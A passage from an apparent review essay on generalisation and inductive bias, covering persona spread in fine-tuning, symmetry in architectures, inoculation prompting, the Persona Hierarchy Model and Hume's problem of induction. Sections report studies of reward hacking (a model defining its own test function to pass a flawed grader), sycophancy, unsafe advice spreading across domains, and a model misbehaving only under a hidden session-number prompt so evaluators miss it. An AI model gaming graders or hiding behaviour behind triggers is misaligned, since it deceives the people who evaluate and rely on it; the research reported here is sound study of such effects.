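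This can happen without a teacher. Clarke and colleagues repeated the bird experiment on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with every request for an archaic name coming from a user called Michael. After training on these examples alone, the model showed a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to general questions from Michael. When the training set also included modern bird names for other users, the rate was 71.9%, and answers to other users remained mostly modern.

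They suggest a regression model as an explanation. For example, let the strength of the trait be $3w_1t + w_2m$, where $t$ is 1 if the prompt asks for a bird and $m$ is 1 if it comes from Michael. The factor of 3 reflects that the language model represents the task more strongly than the name. If every training example has $t = m = 1$ and a trait strength of 1, the smallest weights that fit are $w_1 = 0.3$ and $w_2 = 0.1$. The task then contributes 0.9 and the name 0.1, so a general question from Michael gets only 0.1. If we add examples in which other users ask for a bird and get modern names, the strength must be 0 when $t = 1$ and $m = 0$. The weights are then $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$, so the same general question from Michael gets 1.

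The archaic names were the same in both cases. An inspector who tested only the names would have concluded that they were nearly harmless.

### Goblins at OpenAI

A similar spread has happened in a commercial product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later traced the habit to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

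During reinforcement learning, a reward for sounding nerdy tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. It scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked. The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but as mentions increased under that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

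OpenAI concludes that the habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins transferred from Nerdy training to other contexts. The comparison with and without the prompt supports this, though the same proportional rise from a much lower starting point is a much smaller absolute rise. As a second cause, OpenAI says that some of the models' answers went back into the data for later fine-tuning, and a search of GPT-5.5's data found many examples containing these words. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but used the words more than GPT-5.4 had. Part of that increase may be imitation of training data rather than generalisation from one persona to another, and the published figures don't separate the two.

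### Predicting how far a persona spreads

Researchers discovered these cases only after training. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could estimate how far a persona spreads to other domains from how strongly a model has learned it in the training domain. They used five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For an "unsafe" persona, they trained models on dangerous advice about medicine or extreme sports, then tested them on the other topic and on cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social life. For a "sycophantic" persona, they trained models on answers that agreed with users' mistakes about law or medicine, and also tested them on finance, security and sports. Another language model judged the answers.

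The researchers plotted each model's rate of unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain against its rate in another, after a probit transform. The probit of a rate is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. This spreads out rates near 0% and 100%, where a plot of plain percentages would squeeze them together. On the new scale, the relation was close to a straight line:

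$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{train}})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit, $\alpha$ is the intercept and $\beta$ is the slope. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite probit, so the researchers counted $k$ matching answers out of $n$ as a rate of $(k+0.5)/(n+1)$.

Suppose a model trained on medical advice gives unsafe answers to 230 of 256 medical questions, and someone wants to estimate its rate of unsafe answers about home repairs. The slope for this pair of domains was between 0.56 and 0.70, depending on the judging procedure. This example uses a slope of 0.6 and assumes an intercept of −0.5.

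1. The adjusted medical rate is $230.5/257$, or 89.7%.
2. Its probit is 1.26.
3. The line gives $-0.5 + 0.6 \times 1.26 = 0.26$.
4. The share of the bell curve to the left of 0.26 is 60%, which is the predicted rate for home repairs.

If a lower learning rate had left the medical rate at 50%, the prediction would be 31%.

With all five models pooled, the fitted line accounted for at least 90% of the variation ($R^2 \geq 0.9$) for each of 14 pairs of domains. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or length of training mostly moved a model along the same line. For the larger Qwen2.5 model, training a small set of added weights instead of the full network changed the slope by at most 0.13. These changes to training therefore reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by making the model learn less of it in the first place.

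A high pooled $R^2$ is weaker evidence than it seems, because the learning rates covered six orders of magnitude and the runs ranged from almost no learning to very strong learning. Any two measured rates that both rise with training would be strongly related over such a range. Mukherjee and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they fitted the line on four models and used it to predict the fifth. They held out each model in turn, for 18 pairs of domains. Here, an $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the line does no better than guessing the held-out model's own average every time.

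| | Unsafe advice | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Median $R^2$, new model | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Median $R^2$, new family of models | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Tests with a new model where $R^2$ was below 0 | 7 of 50 | 0 of 40 |
| Median error in the predicted rate, new model | 10.1 points | 9.9 points |

A prediction of 60% for a new model is therefore useful but rough. The line is also different for some models. When the training domain was extreme sports and the test domain was medicine, its slope was 0.16 for OLMo-3 and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others.

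These rates depend on the judge's standard. In a large sample of answers about medicine and home repairs, the main judge rated 25.4% unsafe, while a judge using the criteria from the original work on emergent misalignment rated 4.3% misaligned. Most of what spread in this study was dangerous advice rather than open malice, though the slopes were similar under both standards.

Persona prompts, which ask a model to answer as a particular kind of person without further training, show a similar limit. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how attributes such as age or risk tolerance change a model's answers, before and after assistant training. In some models, the pattern of changes helped to predict answers to new questions. Patterns from other models added almost nothing to predictions for a new model beyond a general adjustment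 for how strongly it responds.

### Training only the later layers

The slope did change when Mukherjee and colleagues restricted training to three consecutive layers. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers gave a shallower slope than training the first three in all 10 pooled pairs of domains, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models. From medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. The lines fitted less well when training was restricted this way, and only 17 of 28 reached an $R^2$ of 0.9.

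A shallower slope doesn't by itself mean less spread, because the intercept can differ too, so the researchers compared pairs of runs with almost the same rate of unsafe answers in the training domain. Training the last layers gave a lower rate in the new domain in 63.2% of the 1,450 comparisons, with a median difference of only 2 percentage points. But where both runs had learned the behaviour well, with rates of at least 50% in the training domain, training the last layers gave a lower rate in 94.4% of comparisons, with a median difference of 28 points.

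Sycophancy rates in the new domains were about the same as in the training domain whichever layers were trained, as if the models did not distinguish between the topics. The cause of the layer effect on unsafe advice is still unknown. Adding an "unsafe" direction to the activations worked best in the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth, which seems to count against the explanation that later layers matter less because the relevant features are elsewhere.

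### Training that fits two behaviours

Another set of experiments used conflict tests for instructions rather than traits. In one case, each training prompt told the model to answer in the language given by a tag, which was always English, so following the tag and always answering in English produced the same behaviour. The model, usually a large version of Qwen, already followed the tag at least 95% of the time, so there was almost nothing for training to correct.

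The experimenters nevertheless trained it on answers that GPT-4o mini had written to the same prompts. Afterwards, the model tended to answer in English even when the tag specified Spanish. Both the original model and GPT-4o mini would have followed the Spanish tag, so the training produced a behaviour that neither had before. When the experimenters swapped the languages and trained the model on Spanish answers, it still followed a tag for English.

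| Training prompts | Test prompts | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Tag for English | Tag for Spanish | Answers in English |
| Tag for Spanish | Tag for English | Follows the tag |
| Tags for English, French and German | Tag for Spanish | Follows the tag |
| Tags for English, British English and Scottish English | Tag for Spanish | Answers in some form of English |
| "Mention plants" | "Mention animals" | Mentions plants |
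| "Mention elephants" | "Mention cats" | Follows the instruction |

Formality gave a similar result. The prompt told the model to write like a seven-year-old if the year was 2025 and like an academic otherwise, and in training the year was always 2025. When the year changed to 2026, the model still wrote like a seven-year-old. Rules like this, where a single value in the prompt selects the behaviour, almost always led to a switch. Switches were much rarer when the training prompts asked directly for one behaviour and the test prompts asked directly for the other.

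Training might simply have damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. The experimenters at first counted a switch only if the model kept 90% of its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. After a reader raised this concern, they also required it to keep 90% of its scores on olympiad problems and on a test of instruction-following. Under the stricter rule, training the model on its own answers looked more effective, because it does less damage. The other main conclusions stayed the same. Adding unrelated instruction-following examples, up to 90% of the training data, did not prevent the switches.

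The regression model for Michael and the birds suggests a partial explanation. A tag that never varies in training carries no information, so regularisation can move its effect into behaviour that doesn't depend on the tag. Tags for three different languages force the model to keep using the tag, just as modern bird names for other users forced the regression to separate the name from the task. However, this doesn't explain why other unused skills survive the same training, or why English and Spanish gave different results. The experimenters suggest that the languages differ because Qwen was trained on much more English, but they don't find this very satisfying, and they doubt that any short theory covers all their cases.

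Whether varied tags preserved the model's use of the tag depended on how they differed. French and German provided enough variety, but British and Scottish English did not. Most people could have guessed that, but few would have guessed that plants and animals would give a different result from elephants and cats.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, showed machine-learning researchers examples from 64 fine-tuning datasets and asked them to predict a side effect of training on each. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would have given 50%. A frontier language model was right 86% of the time on the same datasets, so the data contain clues that people miss. However, larger models were not reliably better at the task.

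Nobody can yet work out from a new dataset alone which other prompts a model will treat as similar to those in the dataset. The probit line can be used to estimate how much unsafe advice about home repairs will accompany a given amount about medicine, but fitting it requires rates from both domains for several trained models.

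## Ways to change a model's bias

Nobody can reliably predict from a dataset how a model will generalise, so developers who want a particular generalisation have to change the model's bias and test the result. They can do this at every stage of building the model, from designing its architecture to the last round of fine-tuning.

### Architecture

Designers often know that a certain change to the input should either leave the answer alone or change it in a predictable way. Write $g$ for the change, such as a rotation. A function $f$ is invariant to $g$ if $f(g\cdot x) = f(x)$ for every input, and equivariant if

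$$f(g\cdot x) = g\cdot f(x)$$

Rotating a molecule does not change its energy, so energy is invariant to rotation. The forces on its atoms rotate with it, so they are equivariant.

The shared filter of a convolutional network makes it equivariant to shifts. To see what sharing does to generalisation, take a detector that has to respond to one bright pixel anywhere in a row of ten. If each position has its own weight, so that $f = \sum_i w_ix_i$, the tangent kernel between a bright pixel at position 3 and one at position 7 is zero. Learning about one position then has no effect on the other. If all positions share a weight, so that $f = w\sum_i x_i$, the kernel is 1, and an example at one position teaches the detector about all ten. (Adding up the filter's responses, as this detector does, turns equivariance into invariance.)

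*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) removed most of this structure. Its vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them like the words of a sentence, and at the start of training it has no information about which patches are neighbours. It did much worse than a ResNet-50 that used a similar amount of computation when both were trained on 9 million images, but better when they were trained on 90 million or more. After training, the model's position codes for nearby patches had become similar, so it had learned from the data some of what convolution builds in.

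Built-in structure saves a network from having to learn a pattern from examples, but this helps less as examples accumulate, while the drawbacks remain. A hard symmetry constraint excludes functions that break the symmetry, and photographs break rotational symmetry because the sky is usually at the top. Specialised operations can also be slow to run. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) connects this to Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", which says that building in prior knowledge helps in the short term but holds back the long-run progress that comes from scaling general methods. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, dropped the built-in equivariance of AlphaFold 2.

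But the case against built-in structure is weaker than these examples suggest. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) notes that ResNets reached similar accuracy to vision transformers once researchers trained them with modern methods. In two larger studies, building in a symmetry also helped at every scale when the symmetry was exact, as it is in much of physics.

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024), a standard transformer and an equivariant one predicted the motion of colliding objects. With practically unlimited data and a training budget of $C$ arithmetic operations, the best losses followed

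$$L_{\text{standard}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}$$

For $C = 10^{18}$, the equivariant model's loss is about half the standard model's. This gap might never close with more compute, because the two exponents are the same within the margin of error. Extrapolating the formulas gives a crossover near $10^{27}$ operations, but the largest experiment used $10^{19}$. Comparing the models by operation count also favours the equivariant model somewhat, because its operations use current hardware less efficiently.

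Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. The performance gap between networks with and without built-in symmetry widened with more computing power. The networks also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry, but using richer geometric features within a single equivariant design also improved the scaling. Penalising a network for breaking the symmetry did not give the same benefit as building it in. At least for exact symmetries, this counts against Wilson's view that soft constraints can replace hard ones.

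### Activation functions

Developers can also change what each unit computes. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for the activation function best suited to a given dataset. They represented the function as about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network from new random weights with the function held fixed, and an outer loop moved the points to lower the loss on held-out data.

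For image classification, the search for better activation functions hardly improved on the ReLU. When it started from a ReLU, it ended close to the GELU, which engineers had already found by trial and error. The usual simplicity bias therefore seems near-optimal for this task. But the learned activation functions did clearly better than the ReLU when the same kind of network had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes. The more accurate networks also computed more complex functions, measured by how much the output rose and fell along a straight line between two training inputs.

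Results were similar on tables of data. On 16 datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. In a table, a small change such as Friday to Saturday can change the answer abruptly, and a preference for smooth functions makes such patterns hard to learn. On modular addition, where the answer is the remainder of a sum, networks with a learned, wave-like function reached high test accuracy about ten times faster. A single function optimised for 22 such algorithmic tasks scored 61.5, compared with 19.9 for the ReLU, on a scale where 100 means matching the best result on every task.

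These were mostly small, fully connected networks, so the gains may not carry over to larger designs that already adjust the bias in other ways. The search also requires held-out examples of the desired generalisation. In one test, each training image showed a digit beside a photograph, and either was enough to predict the label. A ReLU network used only the digit, so its accuracy was at chance on images where only the photograph was informative. With validation images of that kind, the search found a function that steered the network towards the photograph. But this preference faded with longer training, and a ReLU network did better when it trained on unambiguous images from the start.

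### Examples that separate cues

Breaking the correlation between two cues was therefore more effective in that test than changing the units. Geirhos and colleagues had done the same for texture by repainting photographs, and Warstadt and colleagues for surface cues in language with a few unambiguous sentences. But someone has to know which cues to separate and be able to produce examples that separate them.

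Augmentation does this for a family of changes at once by adding altered copies of each training item with the same label. In the experiments with colliding objects, it made the standard transformer as data-efficient as the equivariant one, provided that training made thousands of passes through the data. According to *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023), augmentation can also increase equivariance in a network's internal features.

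A network trained on altered copies of its data sees only a limited number of them, so how far it generalises beyond them depends on its other biases. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained a small transformer to classify three-dimensional objects given as sets of points. It needed few copies to learn that shifts and changes of size don't change an object's class, and more for rotations. Combinations of these changes were harder to learn. It needed far more copies for stretching and shearing, which alter angles, and its accuracy on them was still lower.

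The researchers then trained on small changes and tested on larger ones. The transformer's invariance extended beyond the range it had trained on, while a simpler network called DeepSets fell almost to random guessing on shifted objects. The way a transformer compares points explains part of its success. Its attention layers give each pair of points $x_i$ and $x_j$ a score proportional to

$$x_i^\top B\,x_j$$

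where training sets the matrix $B$. If $B$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score depends only on the dot product of the two points, which no rotation changes. A few rotated copies that push $B$ towards this form can therefore teach the network about every rotation. In trained models, the attention scores did stay nearly constant as the objects turned.

Such transfer isn't guaranteed. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that vision models were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less so on out-of-distribution images. The gaps were similar for convolutional networks and vision transformers. Augmentation can also teach a false symmetry. For example, if someone trained a digit classifier on upside-down copies of digits, some 6s would look like 9s.

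### Synthetic tasks that carry a prior

A designer can also use training data to give a network an explicit prior. They draw many small tasks from the prior and train the network to learn each one from a few examples. Suppose 80% of the tasks sort toy blocks by shape and 20% sort them by colour. After seeing only the blue cube and the red sphere, the network would minimise its expected loss by giving the blue sphere a 20% chance of staying put, as the Bayesian block learner with those prior weights did.

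McCoy and Griffiths (2025) used this method to transfer the inductive biases of a Bayesian model of language into a neural network. The network could then learn formal linguistic patterns from limited data, as well as parts of English syntax from naturally occurring sentences. The method requires a prior that researchers can sample tasks from. If the real task is unlike the samples, the network may follow the prior anyway, as TimesFM did when it continued a polynomial as a wave.

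### Documents about how AI systems behave

Pretraining text includes many stories and arguments about AI systems that deceive or harm people. A language model might generalise from these to its own behaviour, an effect researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice and others (2026) tested this by training models on synthetic documents. Those trained on accounts of misaligned AI chose the aligned answer to multiple-choice questions about 60% of the time, compared with about 75% for those trained on accounts of aligned AI.

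OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports an attempt to repeat this in a more realistic training process. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, and added a midtraining stage between pretraining and reasoning training. They trained one version on 230,000 documents in which AI systems choose an aligned action, and another on the same number in which AI systems choose a misaligned one. A third version skipped midtraining. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

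On questions like those the documents were based on, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than Tice and others had found, and they were smaller still on questions from a textbook. In tests of ordinary chat, the aligned and misaligned versions usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version without the documents. The misaligned version did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being, and the aligned version did better on a test of whether the model would blackmail someone. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

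The documents therefore had little effect far from the situations they described. OpenAI suggests that both sets may have helped in chat by making alignment a more prominent topic, whatever the AI in the story did. These are early results from one collection of documents, which may have been too small or introduced too late. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, 6,000 bad answers were enough to change a model's behaviour broadly. One possible reason for the difference is that those examples trained the assistant's own answers, while most of these documents described an AI from the outside.

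### Inoculation prompting

Fine-tuning offers more direct control. Training only the later layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice in some cases, and retraining vision models to better match human similarity judgements changed which images they grouped together. Developers can use another method, inoculation prompting, when the training examples show a trait they don't want. They add an instruction to the training prompts telling the model to show that trait, then leave the instruction out when they use the model.

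The idea is that the instruction already produces the trait, so training has little reason to make the model show it without being asked. But any fixed prompt might have a similar effect, because the model can learn to behave as in the examples only when that prompt is present. A simple regression separates the two explanations. Suppose the training answers are in French, which developers want, and playful, which they don't. Let the strength of either trait be

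$$w_0 + (e + w_p)\,p$$

where $p$ is 1 if the training prompt is present and 0 otherwise, and $e$ is how strongly the prompt produced the trait before training. If every example has $p=1$ and a trait strength of 1, the smallest weights that fit are $w_0 = w_p = (1-e)/2$. The strength that remains without the prompt is $w_0$. The table assumes that asking for a playful answer gives $e=0.8$ for playfulness and $e=0$ for French. It also assumes that with many rewordings, no single wording is frequent enough to get a weight of its own.

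| Prompt during training | Playfulness afterwards | French afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One fixed request for a playful answer | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| One irrelevant sentence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Many rewordings of the request | 0.2 | 1 |

Experiments with Qwen2.5 gave roughly this pattern. A fixed request for playful answers suppressed both the French and the playfulness, and irrelevant sentences also suppressed some traits. Using thousands of rewordings of the request restored most of the French but only slightly increased the playfulness.

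The experimenters repeated tests from two papers on inoculation prompting in seven set-ups. In most of the other set-ups, rewording the request also brought back the unwanted trait. For models trained on bad medical advice or insecure code, just using different standard system prompts (fixed instructions that come before the user's message) in training and testing reduced the measured misalignment. In one set-up, by contrast, irrelevant prompts did not suppress Spanish or capital letters at all.

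The experimenters conclude that conditional learning explains part of the reported benefit of inoculation, but they can't say how much. Some inoculation prompts also ask for exactly what the examples contain, so training has almost nothing to correct. The model may then seem protected from one trait when it has learned very little from the examples at all.

### The Persona Hierarchy Model

A trait learned under one system prompt sometimes stays with that prompt and sometimes spreads to all of them. To explain this, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) hypothesise in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant that appears without special instructions, which also influences its behaviour under other prompts. Training under a prompt that produces something close to the default would change this shared persona, so the trait would spread, whereas training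 under a prompt that produces a very different persona would mostly change that persona.

They tested this on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B with four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning concisely, confirming users' wrong answers, and writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem (reward hacking). For each behaviour they trained a separate model under each of 15 system prompts, which makes 120 models. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant" and descriptions of an amnesiac, an angel and a merchant. If $B(s)$ is how strongly the trained model shows the behaviour under prompt $s$, the narrowness of what it learned under $s_{\text{train}}$ is

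$$\Delta = B(s_{\text{train}}) - \text{average of } B(s) \text{ over the other prompts}$$

A model that mentions goblins in 60% of answers under its training prompt and 10% under the other prompts has a narrowness of 50 points. To measure how far a prompt is from the default, the researchers averaged the original model's middle-layer activations over 10,000 web texts, with and without the prompt, and calculated the cosine distance between the two averages.

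Behaviours learned under more distant prompts spread less. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, so distance accounts for very roughly half of the variation in Qwen and a third in Llama. The 120 models are weaker evidence than 120 independent results would be, because the results for the four behaviours in both Qwen and Llama reuse largely the same 15 distances.

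The researchers then changed the distance to test whether narrowness would change with it. Before teaching the behaviour, they trained the model to respond to 8,000 web texts under one prompt as it would under another. The table shows the narrowness of behaviours it later learned under a prompt describing a playful, nerdy mentor.

| Earlier training | Mentor's distance from default | Goblins | Confirming wrong answers | Reward hacking |
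|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor answers like the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor answers like the amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Echo answers like the amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Matching the default lowered narrowness in all nine combinations of prompt and behaviour tested. The bottom row is a control in which the earlier training involved two other personas (the "echo" is a consciousness left over from extinct societies). This control hardly changed the mentor's distance, but the narrowness of confirming wrong answers still fell by 9 points, so part of the effect on that behaviour may come from extra training of any kind.

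Ordinary fine-tuning had a similar effect. The model first learned to mention goblins without a system prompt, then learned to confirm wrong answers under other prompts. The earlier training reduced the narrowness of the second behaviour from 20.7 to 7.4 points on average. A model's training history can therefore change how widely it applies what it learns next.

These interventions are good evidence that distance matters, but they don't establish that personas are the reason. Teaching a model to answer the same way with and without a prompt also teaches it to ignore the prompt. The model then has less to tie a new behaviour to, so the behaviour would spread even without a persona. One of the researchers' prompts is a string of random text, which describes no character. Distance may partly measure how distinctive a prompt is, as the inoculation experiments would suggest.

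### Preserving the default persona

Zhao and colleagues also used the idea to limit how far a behaviour spreads. Their persona-preserving regularisation adds a penalty to the usual loss when the model's answers under the default prompt move away from those of the original model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot\mid s_{\text{default}},x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot\mid s_{\text{default}},x)\big)\Big]$$

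Here $f_0$ is the original model, $f_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between their probabilities for each answer. When the researchers trained Qwen to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", it also mentioned them in 39.4% of answers under other prompts. The penalty reduced this to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%.

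They also tried a version of the penalty in reinforcement learning. Qwen had to solve programming problems, but a flaw in the grader let the model get full marks by defining its own test function, as long as the function ran without an error. The table compares the methods under four system prompts, one of which forbade reward hacking.

| Method | Average accuracy | Reward hacking, lowest to highest |
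|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 44.0% | 41.8–54.7% |
| Penalty under the training prompt | 40.3% | 0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 23.3–45.1% |
| Penalty under the default prompt | 44.2% | 0–0.2% |

After ordinary training, the model exploited the flaw in 53.6% of answers even when the prompt forbade it. Both penalties almost eliminated the exploit, but only the one under the default prompt kept the gain in accuracy. That advantage is about 4 percentage points, or six of the 150 test problems, and is based on three training runs per method. With a fifth prompt, which described the flaw and encouraged the model to use it, some exploitation remained, up to 7.6% with the weakest penalty.

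In fine-tuning, the penalty confined a behaviour to its training prompt, but here it also prevented the behaviour under that prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to try the exploit, so reinforcement learning had fewer chances to reward it. That explanation doesn't apply when the training examples themselves contain the bad behaviour, and the penalty can then make the behaviour harder to find. The researchers trained Llama on risky financial advice with "The session number is 849172" as the system prompt. Without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 57.1% of the time under that prompt and 48.8% under others. With the penalty, the rates were 68.8% and 3.3%. An evaluator who didn't know the session number could easily conclude that the model was safe.

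The researchers used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and trained small sets of added weights instead of the full networks. They chose behaviours that are easy to count, and each context was a single fixed system prompt. They leave open whether distance also predicts spread when the context builds up over a conversation or comes from a document, and they don't claim that distance gives a calibrated estimate of how far a given behaviour will spread.

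These results may not hold for larger models. Without earlier training, a model that learned to mention goblins under the mentor prompt did so mostly under that prompt. At OpenAI, however, a habit rewarded under a similar personality spread to the rest of the product. Commercial models' many rounds of training could have brought their personas closer together, but the experiments don't test this at that scale.

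## Whether past success can justify a bias

Ebtekar and colleagues note that people usually defend an inductive bias by saying that it has worked before. This argument has three steps.

1. This bias led to good predictions on many past problems.
2. The new problem is like those problems.
3. So the bias will probably lead to good predictions on the new problem too.

The second step is also a judgement of similarity, but between whole problems instead of single inputs, so Goodman's question of which respects count applies again. Suppose a learner has used shape to predict which toy blocks roll, slide or stack in a hundred problems, and has nearly always been right. The next problem is to predict which blocks get hottest in the sun. It resembles the earlier problems in being about blocks, which suggests using shape again, but it differs in being about heat, for which colour matters more.

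Real track records can mislead in the same way. For example, the ReLU's good record at sorting pictures into classes did not carry over to outputting a digit's value as a number. In *The Problem of Induction*, Henderson gives the simpler example of someone who has been under 40 on every birthday so far. That perfect record gives them no reason to expect to be under 40 on the next one.

### Hume's argument

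David Hume published the classic objection to arguments from past success in 1739, and a shorter version in 1748. In his example, bread has nourished people so far, and they expect the next loaf to do the same. Hume asked what reasoning leads from the past experience to the expectation. It seems to need the uniformity principle, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Henderson reconstructs Hume's argument in eight premises, roughly as follows.

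1. Every argument relies either on reasoning alone or on experience.
2. The inference from past bread to the next loaf presupposes the uniformity principle.
3. Reasoning alone can establish only claims whose denial is a contradiction.
4. Denying the uniformity principle is not a contradiction, since the course of nature could change. (So reasoning alone can't establish it.)
5. Every argument from experience for the principle presupposes the principle.
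6. An argument for a principle may not presuppose that principle. (So experience can't establish it either.)
7. Without an argument for the principle, no chain of reasoning leads from past bread to the next loaf.
8. An inference without such a chain has no justification.

Premises 5 and 6 rule out an appeal to track record. Predictions that relied on uniformity have mostly come true, but concluding that they will continue to do so relies on uniformity again. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) likewise calls it circular to trust inductive reasoning because it has worked in the past.

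Hume didn't think people should stop making such inferences. He attributed them to custom, a natural instinct that may serve people better than reasoning would. In other words, he explained induction by an inductive bias. Scholars still disagree about whether he accepted premise 8 or meant only that reason doesn't produce these inferences.

### The same problem as a count

Ebtekar and colleagues prove a formal counterpart, which they call meta-no-free-lunch. A learner meets $N$ problems in turn, and each one reveals a complete function from $n$ inputs to $k$ outputs. After $m$ problems, the series can continue in $k^{(N-m)n}$ ways. Each of the $k^n$ possible functions comes next in exactly $k^{(N-m-1)n}$ of these continuations.

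To prove this, we can number every possible function. The whole series of problems is then a single function that maps each problem's position to the number assigned to its answer, and the basic counting theorem applies to it as to any other function.

The smallest interesting case has two inputs (0 and 1), two labels (also 0 and 1) and three problems. The answer to each problem is one of four possible functions from inputs to labels. Suppose the answer to both of the first two problems was "copy the input". A learner biased towards copying has a perfect record, and one biased towards flipping the input has got everything wrong. Four possible series of three problems start this way, one for each function that could be the third answer.

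| Third function | Copying learner | Flipping learner |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 50% correct | 50% correct |
| Copy | 100% | 0% |
| Flip | 0% | 100% |
| Always 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

Showing the learner part of the third problem doesn't help. If 0 goes to 0, both "copy" and "always 0" still fit, and they give different outputs for 1. A longer record doesn't help either, because after a thousand copying problems all four functions would still be equally possible for the next one.

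The reply that series of problems usually go on as they began would have to rest on a record of past series, and the same counting argument applies to a series of series. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes the general point that any procedure for deciding when a method is adequate is itself a method, and so has the same problem.

The earlier objection to counting all possibilities equally applies here too. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, argue that counting them equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. The corollary therefore shows only that a track record can't establish by itself that past problems are informative about new ones. It leaves open whether track records are useful in the actual world. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, adds that cross-validation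 also relies on some suitable relation between the problems that come up and the candidate learners, and that nobody has formalised that assumption.

### Starting from a population that knows nothing

Quine traced people's sense of similarity to natural selection, so one might hope that billions of years of evolution could produce a good bias from nothing. Ebtekar and colleagues test this idea in a toy model. Each creature in an infinite population computes some function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18. Each day there is one input, and a creature survives only if its output equals that input. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11.

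If the first population is uniform over all functions, one creature in 19 survives each day. After three days, one in 6,859 is left, and all of these give the right answers for 4, 8 and 11. They would all survive if 4 came up again. But if the fourth day's input is new, such as 0, only one in 19 of them survives, the same as on the first day, because selection on the earlier inputs did not change how the population's answers to other inputs were distributed.

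Selection here follows Bayes' rule exactly, with the first population as the prior, so a small change to that population can have a large effect. Suppose one creature in a thousand copies every input and the rest are uniform as before. After three days, copiers make up about 87% of the survivors, and about 88% of those survivors live through the fourth day.

Ebtekar and colleagues think that real starting populations were never uniform. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, so functions that simple circuits can compute turn up more often than others. Evolution may well explain how people came to have a useful sense of similarity, but that explanation relies on a bias that existed before selection began.

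### Entrenchment

Goodman answered his own riddle by preferring predicates that people have often used successfully in predictions, which he called entrenched. "Green" has a long history of such use and "grue" has almost none. On his view, entrenchment makes a category the right one, rather than being evidence that the category is natural.

*Formalism, Foundations, and Forecast* objects that this way of choosing predictions is arbitrary and only postpones the problem. The objection seems fair. Before $t$, every successful prediction that an emerald would be green would have been just as successful with "grue" in its place. The success of these predictions therefore can't favour "green", which leaves only the fact that people happened to use that word and not the other. For a community that had grown up using "grue" and "bleen", Goodman's rule would support the opposite prediction.

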